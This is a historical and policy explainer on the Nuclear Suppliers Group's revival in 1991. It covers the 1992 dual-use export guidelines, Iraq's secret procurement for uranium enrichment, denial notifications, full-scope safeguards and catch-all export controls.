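# The Revival of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1991 and Its Dual-Use Export Guidelines

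## How did Iraq buy equipment for a secret nuclear programme under the export rules of the time?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of states that export nuclear goods. Its members agree by consensus on guidelines for that trade, and each government applies them through its own law. The group first met in London in 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device, and held its last full meeting of that decade in 1977. It met again at The Hague in March 1991. At Warsaw in April 1992, it adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use items, which are equipment, materials and technology with both industrial and nuclear uses. The members also agreed to sell nuclear goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state accepts international inspection of all its nuclear activities. Much of the pressure for these changes came from the discovery that Iraq had spent the 1980s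 building a secret nuclear weapons programme, largely with industrial goods that no international nuclear export list covered.

### The rules before 1991

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states that join without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material to check that it stays in peaceful use. Article III.2, quoted in Tadeusz Strulak's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), allows a party to supply such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, only if the material comes under safeguards.

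The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared", the phrase that determined which equipment its export rule covered. A lathe that can make parts for a uranium plant can also make parts for a tractor, so the rule does not cover it. In 1971 a committee of exporting states under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, began interpreting the rule. Its 1974 list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. Carlton Thorne, the American official who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* in 1997 that the original list named types of plant without identifying the equipment inside them.

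India's nuclear test in May 1974, which drew on Canadian and American technology, persuaded the United States that the Zangger Committee was not enough. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and would not work through a committee tied to it. The United States therefore invited France, Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, Canada and Japan to separate talks. By September 1977 the group had fifteen members and an agreed text, which the IAEA published in February 1978. These first NSG guidelines added little to the Zangger list, but they went further by applying to every state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the NPT, and by asking suppliers for restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants (which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel).

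Neither set of rules covered dual-use goods or equipment for making the weapon itself, as opposed to the material inside it. They also did not make supply conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear activities and not only the imported item. This last omission mattered less in Iraq's case, because Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on its nuclear material, so it would have met the condition on paper. However, inspectors checked only the material that Iraq declared.

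### Thirteen years without a meeting

The full group met on 20 and 21 September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. Governments kept applying the guidelines at home during those years, and twelve more states agreed to follow them, but nobody revised the text or the list. Experts on the history disagree about why.

Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended meetings in both periods and chaired the one in Warsaw, blames commercial interest. He writes that some suppliers did not want to go beyond the 1977 terms. His example is full-scope safeguards, which the members could not agree on in the 1970s. An attempt to reopen the subject in the mid-1980s also failed. He thinks the Cold War had little to do with it, since countries from both blocs tried to revive the group.

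*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British government files, reports that France had made clear even before the talks began that it would not require full-scope safeguards. When Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, his overriding nuclear concern was the spread of reprocessing, and his administration moved debate on it into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the senior official responsible, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the safeguards question. France also argued against further meetings, saying developing countries would see the suppliers as ganging up on them, but Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue.

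Carlton Thorne sees little to regret in the group's inactivity during those years. He doubts its members could have agreed on any major improvement, and concludes that an active group would have "only solidified its earlier shortcomings". He adds that many adherents expected a meeting of the "London Club", as critics called it, to provoke widespread criticism.

Strulak and Stewart can both be right, since France had plants to sell as well as a doctrine to defend, but Stewart's account has better evidence. Strulak offers his as an opinion and names no government, while the files Stewart cites show that French officials objected to the NPT as discriminatory and also wanted common rules so that suppliers would not undercut one another. Carlton Thorne's argument is harder to judge because it concerns something that did not happen. It is convincing on full-scope safeguards, where France shifted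 only around 1991, but much less so on dual-use goods. Technical agreement was evidently possible, since the Zangger Committee kept meeting through the 1980s and its members from East and West agreed detailed new entries for centrifuge equipment in 1984 and for reprocessing in 1985. When those reviews turned up dual-use items, however, the committee could not list them, because its mandate covered only items "especially designed or prepared". It instead urged members to make their best efforts, an approach that Thorne himself calls ineffective. Stewart's view that an NSG in regular session would probably have become the place to coordinate dual-use controls seems the better reading, though nobody can show that governments would have accepted such controls in 1983, as they did in 1992.

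### Inverters for Pakistan

Some supplier governments knew by the mid-1970s that nuclear programmes might seek dual-use goods that export lists did not cover. Inverters, which change the frequency of an electrical supply, are one example. Lifts and many other machines use them, and certain types also suit the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. Stewart reports that as early as 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy some, and inferred that it was pursuing enrichment. No nuclear export list covered inverters. The NSG was still meeting then, and its members had raised the subject of dual-use items, which they called "grey area" goods, but they never seriously discussed controlling them.

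By October 1978 the group had stopped meeting and Britain had to act alone. An official in the Department of Trade wrote that he still doubted an export control would work and feared its effect on ordinary trade, but he accepted one because he saw no other practicable way to stop the sale. He assumed that in future the government would refuse a licence only where the inverters could be, and probably would be, used with centrifuges. He also insisted that Britain persuade other countries to follow, since Pakistan could otherwise buy them elsewhere.

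Officials listed five countries that they believed made suitable inverters, including the United States, West Germany and Switzerland, and six more that might be able to make them. They approached these governments one by one, but left out a further group that included the Soviet Union, China and India. Britain was wary of giving Moscow an opening in Pakistan, and France preferred informal contacts to working through the NSG. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

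Another British official explained in January 1979 that treating every export of dual-use goods as suspect would badly hurt British exporters, but accepting every reasonable-sounding end use would let some of the goods reach a weapons programme. Over the following years some governments did adopt controls on dual-use goods, though the timing and the goods covered varied from country to country. Iraq started buying equipment for its secret nuclear programme in 1982.

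### Two ways to enrich uranium

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the lighter isotope that a bomb needs, so a weapons programme has to raise that share. Iraq tried several methods and got furthest with two, electromagnetic separation and centrifuges. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through the field of a large magnet, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more tightly, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier atoms towards the wall. Each centrifuge raises the share of the lighter isotope only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Electromagnetic separation needs bulky equipment and a lot of electricity, but the equipment can be built with the parts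 and materials of ordinary heavy industry. Centrifuges are smaller and more efficient, but much harder to make.

Iraq committed itself to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak research reactor in June 1981. Export rules partly influenced its choice of method. Albright (1997) recounts in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that, in a 1981 evaluation, Iraq considered it an advantage of the electromagnetic method that the main equipment was not on international control lists. Jay Davis and David Kay, who had both served as inspectors in Iraq, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq gave up on another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected the necessary purchases to attract attention. The existing controls therefore had some effect, but partly by steering Iraq towards a technology they did not cover.

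### What Iraq bought, and how

The purchases fall into three kinds, and the difference matters because each reflects a different failure.

Iraq misled many of its suppliers about the purpose of their goods, but the goods needed no nuclear export licence. Davis and Kay write that everything the electromagnetic method required, from machine tools to vacuum parts and electronics, was uncontrolled and available to any research laboratory. *EMIS Procurement*, one of the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks that Albright's institute published in 2003, lists the sources: iron for magnets from six European companies, copper from Finland, vacuum pumps from Germany, Switzerland and Japan, graphite from France and Britain, and power supplies from several countries including the United States. A Yugoslav state company constructed the buildings of the main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, under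 a contract worth more than $100 million. The company's managers believed they were building workshops for heavy military equipment. Davis and Kay leave open whether the large quantities should have alerted intelligence agencies.

Some of the goods Iraq bought needed a national export licence and got one. The best record of these licences is American. A 1978 law already required the United States to keep its own list of dual-use goods that could matter for nuclear explosives. In March 1991 the Commerce Department released details of its licences for exports to Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. There were 771, worth more than $1.5 billion, and the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* reviews them.

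That total overstates what Iraq obtained for its nuclear programme. Over $1 billion of it was for cargo trucks that the sellers never shipped, according to the analysis's first footnote. Much of the remaining half a billion dollars or so had little to do with nuclear weapons. Aircraft, helicopters and engines for the air force and the state airline came to nearly $70 million, and other licences were for radar parts or equipment useful in making missiles. The list also records only permissions to export, so it does not show which of the other goods reached Iraq. Approvals for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the most obviously nuclear buyer, came to a little over $3 million.

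The record shows that the applications received little scrutiny. The government had an interagency group to examine exports of nuclear concern, but it saw only 24 of the 771 cases. Iraq's atomic energy commission won approval for ten items from the special nuclear list, and the group reviewed only three of them. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns for stricter controls, wanted Congress to take dual-use licensing away from the Commerce Department, and its interpretation of the evidence reflects that aim, but the referral figures come from the department's own records.

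One American case does not fit neatly under either listed or unlisted goods. In 1989 a New Jersey company told the Commerce Department that a furnace it planned to sell to Iraq could aid a nuclear programme. Officials replied that the sale needed no licence. The White House blocked the shipment in June 1990, after someone outside the government had alerted the Pentagon.

**Illegal or deceptive transfers** mattered most for the centrifuges. In 1987 Iraq acquired part of H+H Metalform, a German maker of machine tools, and through it reached German centrifuge specialists. According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, two of these specialists flew to Baghdad in August 1988 with classified drawings of a European centrifuge far better than the old American design Iraq had been struggling with. Iraqi officials later said the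 visit gave them "a clear road". In 1994 a German court convicted senior H+H officials over exports for conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge help in 1995 and 1996 and brought no further charges against the company's staff.

After obtaining the drawings, Iraq acquired the hardware. Davis and Kay found that Iraq held plenty of special materials and machines for centrifuges that were already under export control, which they call a glaring failure of control. It is often unclear who knew what. An IAEA inspection report that they quote says some manufacturers may not have been aware that Iraq was the final customer, "but the intermediaries certainly were". *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program*, a 1992 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise says that few companies would knowingly have supplied a nuclear weapons programme.

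A longer control list could have stopped some of the unlisted sales, because each would have needed a licence that an official could refuse. Even a late list could have helped, since the electromagnetic programme still depended on imports in 1990, although Iraq had by then learned to make many components at home. But the United States had a list, and its officials approved the computers anyway because Washington lacked proper review and a willingness to refuse. Handing over the classified drawings was already a breach of secrecy, which only better security and enforcement could have prevented. A common list might have helped slightly with the centrifuge hardware, since, as Strulak notes, buyers took advantage of differences between national rules on dual-use goods.

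### What the inspectors found in 1991

The suppliers had met at The Hague two months before the first inspectors reached Iraq, and the United States had been canvassing them about dual-use controls since mid-1990. The inspections revealed the scale of Iraq's secret programme. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect and remove it. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no such items. It submitted a second declaration on 27 April. The IAEA later told the UN Security Council (1997) that this declaration left out Iraq's enrichment plants and weapon development sites.

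Leslie Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) describes the inspections, in which he took part as a member of the agency's Action Team. (He is not the Carlton Thorne of the dual-use talks.) The first team left Vienna on 14 May. It found most of the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared, but no proof of a secret programme. At Tarmiya, however, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for a transformer factory, which is what Iraq said the site was. The second inspection ran from 22 June to 3 July. Guards turned the team away from one military camp. At another, inspectors photographed a convoy of nearly a hundred trucks carrying equipment for electromagnetic separation, and Iraqi security men fired shots.

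Under threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment methods on 7 July, as the third inspection began. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. According to Hansard (1991), the agency's consolidated report on the first two visits reached the Security Council on 17 July. A fourth team, from 27 July to 10 August, visited a site meant for making centrifuges. A fifth, in mid-September, measured the recovered material and arranged the removal of a few grams of plutonium.

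All this time Iraq denied any work on a weapon. The sixth team disproved this between 22 and 30 September, when it seized documents from buildings in central Baghdad, among them a progress report on the development of a bomb. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a car park for four days to try to get the papers back. In October Iraq admitted to the weapons research.

Davis and Kay gave the best-known estimates of the programme's size. They valued its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5–10 billion, and put its workforce at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, citing Kay's own testimony to the US Senate in October 1991. The summary of their article placed Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but in the main text they wrote that nobody knew whether Iraq could have brought the full plant at Tarmiya up to its design performance.

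Later work pushed the date back. Albright, who also took part in the inspections, went through the monthly progress reports seized in Baghdad and found that the electromagnetic machines had broken down constantly and produced a small fraction of what their designers intended. Early inspectors had overestimated output because they misread Iraqi claims about performance. He thinks it highly unlikely that Iraq could have made enough material for its first bomb before 1992 on the most favourable assumptions, or before mid-1993 without a stock of partly enriched uranium to start from, and he would add at least a year or two to either date. The 18 to 30 months, if counted from the bombing of January 1991, end between mid-1992 and mid-1993, so the correction is moderate. He puts the cost of the enrichment effort at more than $1 billion, which does not directly contradict the larger figure because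 it leaves out the rest of the programme.

Albright also describes a faster plan, which became known only after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the programme, defected in August 1995. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the country's research reactor fuel and build a weapon within six months. The work was several months behind when the bombing stopped it, and Albright judges that Iraq could not have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991. The fuel was already under IAEA safeguards, so a dual-use list would not have kept Iraq from getting it.

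The IAEA eventually found no indication that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or had itself produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to reports excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The agency cautioned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable, because no search of a whole country can prove that nothing remains hidden.

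## What brought the suppliers back together, and how do the dual-use guidelines work?

The usual explanation for the group's revival is that suppliers were reacting to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Stewart writes that this discovery appears to have been the main reason for the March 1991 meeting. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), gives two reasons for the dual-use guidelines. One is the Iraqi case, though the history doesn't name the country. The other is that a committee of the NPT's 1990 review conference had urged suppliers to coordinate their controls on goods outside the treaty's export rule.

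The suppliers met at The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991, before the inspections began and four months before Iraq admitted to its enrichment work, so the usual explanation does not fit the dates well.

### What started the talks, and what sped them up

Carlton Thorne, who ran the American effort, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1997 seminar that the effort began well before the Gulf War. The United States had controlled dual-use goods under its own law since 1978 and had tried ever since to convince other suppliers that such controls were needed, mostly by raising awareness. In mid-1990 it opened serious talks on a common arrangement. Officials from key supplier states came to Washington, and in January 1991 an American delegation visited London, Paris, Bonn, Brussels and Stockholm. The delegation was due to fly to Rome the next morning when the war began, and it went home instead. On 21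 February, a week before the ceasefire, Thorne met all 26 states that followed the 1978 guidelines and showed them working drafts of the new rules and list.

Thorne was defending his own project, so he had a motive to date it early. But Strulak, a Pole with no stake in crediting the Americans, also remembers a common view forming towards the end of 1990 that dual-use controls needed tightening. Stewart cites no document for his claim that the discovery of Iraq's programme came first, and in the next sentence he quotes Thorne's objection to it.

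The usual story is still partly right if it includes suspicions about Iraq as well as discoveries there. In June 1990, at about the time the American talks began, the White House blocked a furnace bound for Iraq. Officials may well have been thinking about Iraq, although neither Thorne nor Strulak connects the two events.

The war's effect on the other governments is easier to see. Washington had argued its case for twelve years with little result, then won over 26 other states in little more than a year. Thorne himself gives the war much of the credit for early agreement, and Strulak calls it a major factor because it showed how large the gap in the controls was. The United States had begun the initiative before the war, but the war, and later the inspections, gave it the support it had lacked. The review conference probably helped too, since it let suppliers present the new controls as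 something treaty members had asked for. Suppliers were still wary of looking like a club, and the Netherlands, which called the March meeting, was careful to describe it as a meeting of "adherents".

### What the end of the Cold War changed

The end of the Cold War removed some existing controls. The Western allies had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose list included many dual-use goods. Licence requirements that countries adopted because of CoCom could also catch sales to Iraq or Pakistan, although CoCom was not aimed at them. Stewart notes that some nuclear-related items had come off the list by 1991. British Foreign Office files, as summarised by an online archive, suggest that this loss worried governments. According to *Pages 137-140 from FCO 177-94* (2023), the United States and Britain both cited changes in export controls as a reason to act,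 along with growing awareness of proliferation and attempts by would-be nuclear states to exploit loopholes.

The thaw also improved the mood. Strulak recalls a "stiffness" in London in the 1970s that had gone by the meetings in The Hague and Warsaw. The thaw's effect is easy to overstate, because East and West were already used to working together in the Zangger Committee, and Thorne thinks the later successes may owe a great deal to the relationships formed there. Moscow did not obstruct the group's revival in 1991. Its representative in Vienna told British officials that the group should bring in large customers such as India instead of reconvening in its old form, but when the British asked Moscow directly, they found a view close to their own.

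### From The Hague to Warsaw

The Hague meeting set up a working group on dual-use goods, with Thorne as chair. The group met for a week at a time in The Hague, Brussels, Annapolis and Interlaken, and finished in January 1992.

The suppliers decided early on to give dual-use goods their own list and rules. According to *Pages 51-53 from FCO 177-96*, the Americans argued that the existing guidelines did not suit such goods, which required suppliers to assess risk, monitor the buyer and consult one another. Inspectors can account for the uranium in a reactor but cannot watch every precise lathe in every car plant, so a lathe supplier has to judge the customer before selling. The Americans suggested publishing the new rules as a separate IAEA document. A letter written between the Brussels and Annapolis meetings, summarised in *Pages 77-82 from FCO 177-102* (2023), proposed keeping one document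 in two parts. The members eventually did so, making the 1978 guidelines Part 1 and the dual-use guidelines Part 2.

The Annapolis meeting took place in October 1991, only weeks after inspectors had seized the Iraqi progress report on a bomb. The meeting did not go to plan, according to *Pages 36-39 from FCO 177-103* (2023), and delegates formed a technical sub-group to speed up work on the list. Governments wanted an agreement by then, but alarm about Iraq was not enough to produce one. They still had to settle technical details such as how precise a lathe must be before it needs a licence.

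Several disputes lasted until the final session at Interlaken. *Pages 5-11 from FCO 177/694* mentions prior consent, whether each sale should need an individual licence, and three types of goods: machine tools, carbon fibre and nickel powder. The list the members adopted includes machine tools and fibres, but nickel powder is not among its materials.

The most political dispute was over whether the guidelines should cover sales to states that already had nuclear weapons, which also buy machine tools, some for making warheads. Stewart found that Britain's Ministry of Defence feared other members might apply the guidelines to these sales, which could have made it harder to equip the British weapons programme. The opposing complaint was that rules aimed only at states without nuclear weapons were discriminatory. At Interlaken, the delegates argued over deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon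 state" from the text.

The suppliers settled on a compromise. The published guidelines mention non-nuclear-weapon states once, in the outright ban on supplying goods for weapons work or for nuclear plants outside safeguards. The ban therefore does not cover a German lathe for a British or Chinese warhead factory, although a supplier could still refuse the Chinese sale on more general grounds. However, suppliers are also supposed to obtain a promise that the goods will not be used in any nuclear explosive activity, with no exception for nuclear-weapon states. That clause leaves room for "national law and practices", which is presumably how such sales go ahead.

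Thorne recalls that when the full group met in Warsaw, the only step left on dual-use goods was to adopt the working group's report. All 27 states did so, including Austria, which had joined since the meeting in The Hague. In its statement of 3 April, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called the arrangement the most important export control initiative of recent years. At the same meeting, members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for new nuclear exports. Members promised in diplomatic notes to follow the new rules. The publication record of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Memorandum of Understanding Implementing Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment* (1992) dates the notes to 3 April, except for Russia's, which came on 16 June. According to Hansard (1992), a British minister told Parliament in July that members intended to apply the arrangements by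 the end of the year. Strulak says they took effect on 1 January 1993.

### What the list covers

The guidelines and the list are in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992). The list has about 65 entries under eight headings. Some are for producing nuclear material, such as equipment for separating uranium isotopes or making heavy water. Others relate to the weapon itself, including high explosives, detonators, and cameras fast enough to film an implosion test.

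The list includes several items from earlier cases, such as frequency changers (the inverters that Britain had tried to keep from Pakistan in 1978) and vacuum pumps and high-voltage power supplies, which Iraq bought for electromagnetic separation. It does not include iron and copper, which Iraq bought for the magnets. According to the group's history, an entry has to be both "significant" and "controllable", and a government can hardly license every shipment of copper.

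Most entries define an item by measurements. A milling machine is on the 1992 list if it can coordinate two or more axes at once to cut a contour and also passes any one of several tests. One test is whether it can position itself to better than 0.006 mm along a straight axis, though a note exempts any machine that manages only 0.005 mm or worse along one axis. A machine with two rotary axes for contouring passes another test, regardless of its accuracy. The list also specifies how to measure accuracy. The machine must stand at a constant temperature for twelve hours beforehand, and the instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine.

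With such detail, a manufacturer can tell from its own specifications whether it needs a licence, and a buyer can work out exactly how good a machine it can order without one.

The list's general notes close some of the easier ways around it. The controls apply to second-hand goods as well as new ones. Suppliers should also control a listed component shipped inside an unlisted machine if it is the machine's main element and the buyer could remove it. The controls extend to know-how for developing, making or using a listed item, but not to basic research or anything already public. For a while this made the dual-use rules stricter than the rules for purely nuclear goods. Thorne points out that until 1995 the guidelines controlled the technology for making a remote manipulator (a mechanical arm for handling radioactive material) but not the technology for building a reprocessing plant.

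### When a supplier should refuse

A licence application does not lead automatically to a refusal, even for the most sensitive item on the list. The guidelines' "basic principle" gives three grounds on which a supplier should say no:

- The goods are for use in a nuclear explosive activity, or in nuclear work outside safeguards, in a state without nuclear weapons.
- There is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such an activity.
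- The sale would be contrary to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The definitions are broad. Explosive activity includes research on any component of a bomb. Work counts as outside safeguards if the plant has no obligation to accept inspection, or if it has one and fails to honour it, as happened in Iraq in the 1980s.

Officials rarely know that a machine will go into a bomb factory, so in practice their decisions often depend on the risk of diversion. The guidelines list factors for them to consider but do not rank these factors or define an unacceptable risk. Officials consider whether the receiving country has joined the NPT or a similar treaty and accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, whether it has nuclear plants outside safeguards, and whether its government's conduct supports non-proliferation. For the particular sale, they ask whether the item suits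 the stated use and the use suits the buyer, whether the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and whether the buyer has engaged in secret or illegal procurement, diverted goods before, or been refused them.

Iraq would have done well on the first of these factors. The questions about the particular sale might have exposed Iraq's purchases if officials had asked them and received honest answers.

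Before approving a sale, the supplier should obtain a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be. It should also obtain an assurance from the buyer's side that neither the goods nor any copy of them will be used in weapons work or unsafeguarded nuclear activity. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that nobody will pass the goods, or a copy, to a third country without the supplier's consent.

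The value of these promises depends on whether anyone checks that they are kept. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, described the American procedure in 1994. The Commerce Department had to refer applications for these licences to the Department of Energy, which had delegated some of its review back to Commerce. Either department could send a doubtful case to an interagency group, and officials could request checks before granting a licence or after the goods had shipped. The guidelines do not require members to carry out such checks.

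### Denial notifications, and why nobody has a veto

The memorandum of understanding, the third part of the arrangement, is meant to deal with buyers who are refused by one supplier and try another, which common rules alone do not prevent. When a member refuses a licence for a listed dual-use item, it notifies the others through a point of contact, a role that Japan's mission to the IAEA in Vienna took on. Other members should then consult the government that refused the sale before approving it themselves. The notices are confidential because publishing them would warn the buyer to disguise its next attempt. The memorandum also provides for at least one meeting a year and lets members keep unwelcome governments out.

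Early notices were slow to reach members, so the group introduced a computerised system. Thorne reports that almost every member had it by 1997. According to the group's history, nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the notices are confidential.

After consulting, the second government decides for itself. This is the main difference from CoCom, where a member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no list of forbidden countries. Changing the guidelines or admitting a new member does require consensus, so any member can block either.

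Stewart's files show that French officials had wanted to avoid a nuclear CoCom as early as 1975. By 1992, Russia's membership in the group was a further practical obstacle to vetoes, since it is hard to imagine Washington and Moscow letting each other block their exports. The drawback of having no vetoes is that a refusal binds only the state that made it. A second supplier can consult and then sell without breaking the procedure, and Thorne stresses that the arrangement contains no penalties.

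### A machine tool, from order to refusal

Suppose a factory orders a milling machine from a manufacturer in a member state (the first supplier). The factory's country has joined the NPT and accepts safeguards but does not belong to the group. The machine coordinates three axes and has a positioning accuracy of 0.004 mm on each, so it is on the list and the manufacturer applies for a licence.

The factory states that it will use the machine to make housings for irrigation pumps, names the building that will house it, and gives the required assurance. Its government's record looks good. However, the licensing officer consults an engineer, who says that pump housings do not need nearly that much accuracy. The officer also learns that the trading company handling the order once tried to buy high-strength steel under a false name. Although this does not prove that the factory is working on centrifuges,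 the officer only needs to find that the risk of diversion is unacceptable. The first supplier refuses the licence and sends a notification through the point of contact.

A month later the factory orders a similar machine from a second member state. The licensing officer there finds the notice and should not approve the sale before consulting the first government. The officer may then learn of the engineer's opinion and the steel affair, which would otherwise have been missed. The second government should also weigh the earlier refusal itself. It will probably refuse as well, but it may grant the licence if it decides that the evidence is weak or that a visit to the factory would settle the matter.

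The factory could still order through a new company whose name the second officer would not recognize. It could also settle for a three-axis machine accurate to 0.01 mm, which is not on the list if it meets none of the other criteria, and do the finishing by hand. Or it could buy from a country outside the group, whose officials would not have seen the notice.

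## What did full-scope safeguards and catch-all controls add, and have the rules held?

At Warsaw the members also changed the conditions a state must accept to import anything on the trigger list. Suppose a country outside the NPT imports a reactor and builds its own plant nearby to enrich locally mined uranium. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) lists the three conditions the Zangger Committee attached to such a sale: the buyer promises not to use the reactor's nuclear material in explosives, places that material under IAEA safeguards, and re-exports only to states that accept safeguards on the item. Inspectors can then account for all the fuel in the imported reactor, but they have no right to enter the enrichment plant, and the country breaks no agreement by running it.

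Full-scope safeguards legally close this gap. The country must put all its nuclear material under inspection before the supplier ships the reactor, so it has to declare the plant, give it up or cheat. If it cheats, the condition doesn't help inspectors find the plant.

In August 1975 Britain looked for a middle option. Under a scheme that Stewart found in the files, if safeguarded material passed through a plant, the plant would also come under safeguards. The country in the example could have avoided that by keeping its own uranium separate from the imported fuel.

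### From deadlock to declaration

France opposed a common rule in the 1970s, so governments adopted full-scope safeguards one by one. The United States did so by law in 1978, and Germany and others followed. Carlton Thorne told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1997 seminar that most of these policies were general statements that the government would require full-scope safeguards for any significant new supply arrangement, without defining "significant", "new" or "full-scope safeguards".

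France had indicated by March 1991 that it was ready to accept the condition, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Stewart attributes the change partly to the discovery of Iraq's programme. He also cites France's wish to launch disarmament initiatives, which its absence from the treaty would have undermined, and the weakening of de Gaulle's arguments after the Cold War. The last two motives fit the dates better, since inspectors did not reach Iraq until May 1991. Other suppliers announced the policy during 1991, and the organisers warned the rest to come to Warsaw with authority to agree.

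The delegates then had to define the policy in writing. Thorne recalls that the result exceeded all expectations. In 1975 seven governments could not agree to require full-scope safeguards even for the sale of a complete enrichment plant, and now 27 would require them for every item on the trigger list, however small. The wording that the Nuclear Suppliers Group published at Warsaw was narrower and still covered "all significant, new nuclear exports" to states without nuclear weapons. The members added the policy to the guidelines at Lucerne the following year.

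The suppliers allowed two exceptions to the full-scope safeguards requirement. In exceptional cases, a supplier may provide items essential to the safe operation of an existing plant, but only if that plant is under safeguards. A supplier may also honour existing contracts, although a British note quoted by Stewart records a presumption that suppliers would bring these into line with the requirement as soon as possible.

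### Which states the condition affected

Iraq already met the condition on paper, so it was not one of them. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000) explains that Iraq also put much of its effort into building its own trigger-list equipment, which a condition on imports could not restrict.

The condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed outside the NPT and kept some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors. A state could meet the condition without joining the treaty. Brazil had not yet joined in 1997, but its full-scope safeguards agreement had been in force since March 1994, so Britain could sell it trigger-list goods.

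To deal with cases like Iraq's, members adopted a separate "non-proliferation principle" at Madrid in 1994. Under it, a supplier authorises a trigger-list export only if it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Until then, Thorne notes, the only test for such exports had been whether the buyer had a full-scope safeguards agreement. A supplier can now refuse a buyer that has one, as it already could under the dual-use guidelines.

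Finding hidden plants was a job for the IAEA, whose board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol tells the agency much more about its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit and take samples at places where the state has declared no nuclear material. In the example above, they could follow up a suspicion about the enrichment plant.

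Louis Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group: What You Need to Know* (2025) explains that states under the protocol also report their exports of certain nuclear equipment to the IAEA, using a list based on the group's own. The agency can compare these reports with what the importing state declares. The list leaves out dual-use goods, so purchases like Iraq's vacuum pumps would not appear in the reports. The IAEA has long wanted to see members' notices of refused exports, which would fill part of that gap, but the group has not agreed to share them. Some members worry about the commercial secrets in them.

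The protocol is voluntary, and the guidelines make it a condition only for the most sensitive exports, those for enrichment and reprocessing.

### Controls on goods that are not on any list

A buyer can use a published control list to see which goods to avoid. Governments can add entries, but other goods will still fall just outside them. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for any item that may be going to a weapons programme, whether or not it is on the list.

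The United States announced a broad set of catch-all controls, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, in December 1990. The European Union included one in its 1994 regulation on dual-use goods. Roger Heathcote, the head of British export control, explained at the 1997 seminar that the EU control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows or suspects that the goods will support a programme to develop weapons of mass destruction, or if the authorities tell it so. Official notice matters because governments often have intelligence that an honest manufacturer lacks.

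Catch-all controls are meant to cover exports like the furnace that a New Jersey company planned to sell to Iraq in 1989. Under a rule like Europe's, the company's own suspicion could have been enough to require a licence, but an official would still have had to refuse the licence to stop the sale.

The NSG added a catch-all clause to the dual-use guidelines at Göteborg in 2004. A. Q. Khan's network had become public a few months earlier. Khan had taken European centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and later supplied the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The NSG's history does not name Khan as a reason for the clause, but the Australia Group (2004), which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, cited the network's exposure as part of the background to its meeting that June. In April, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had also required all states to have export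 controls.

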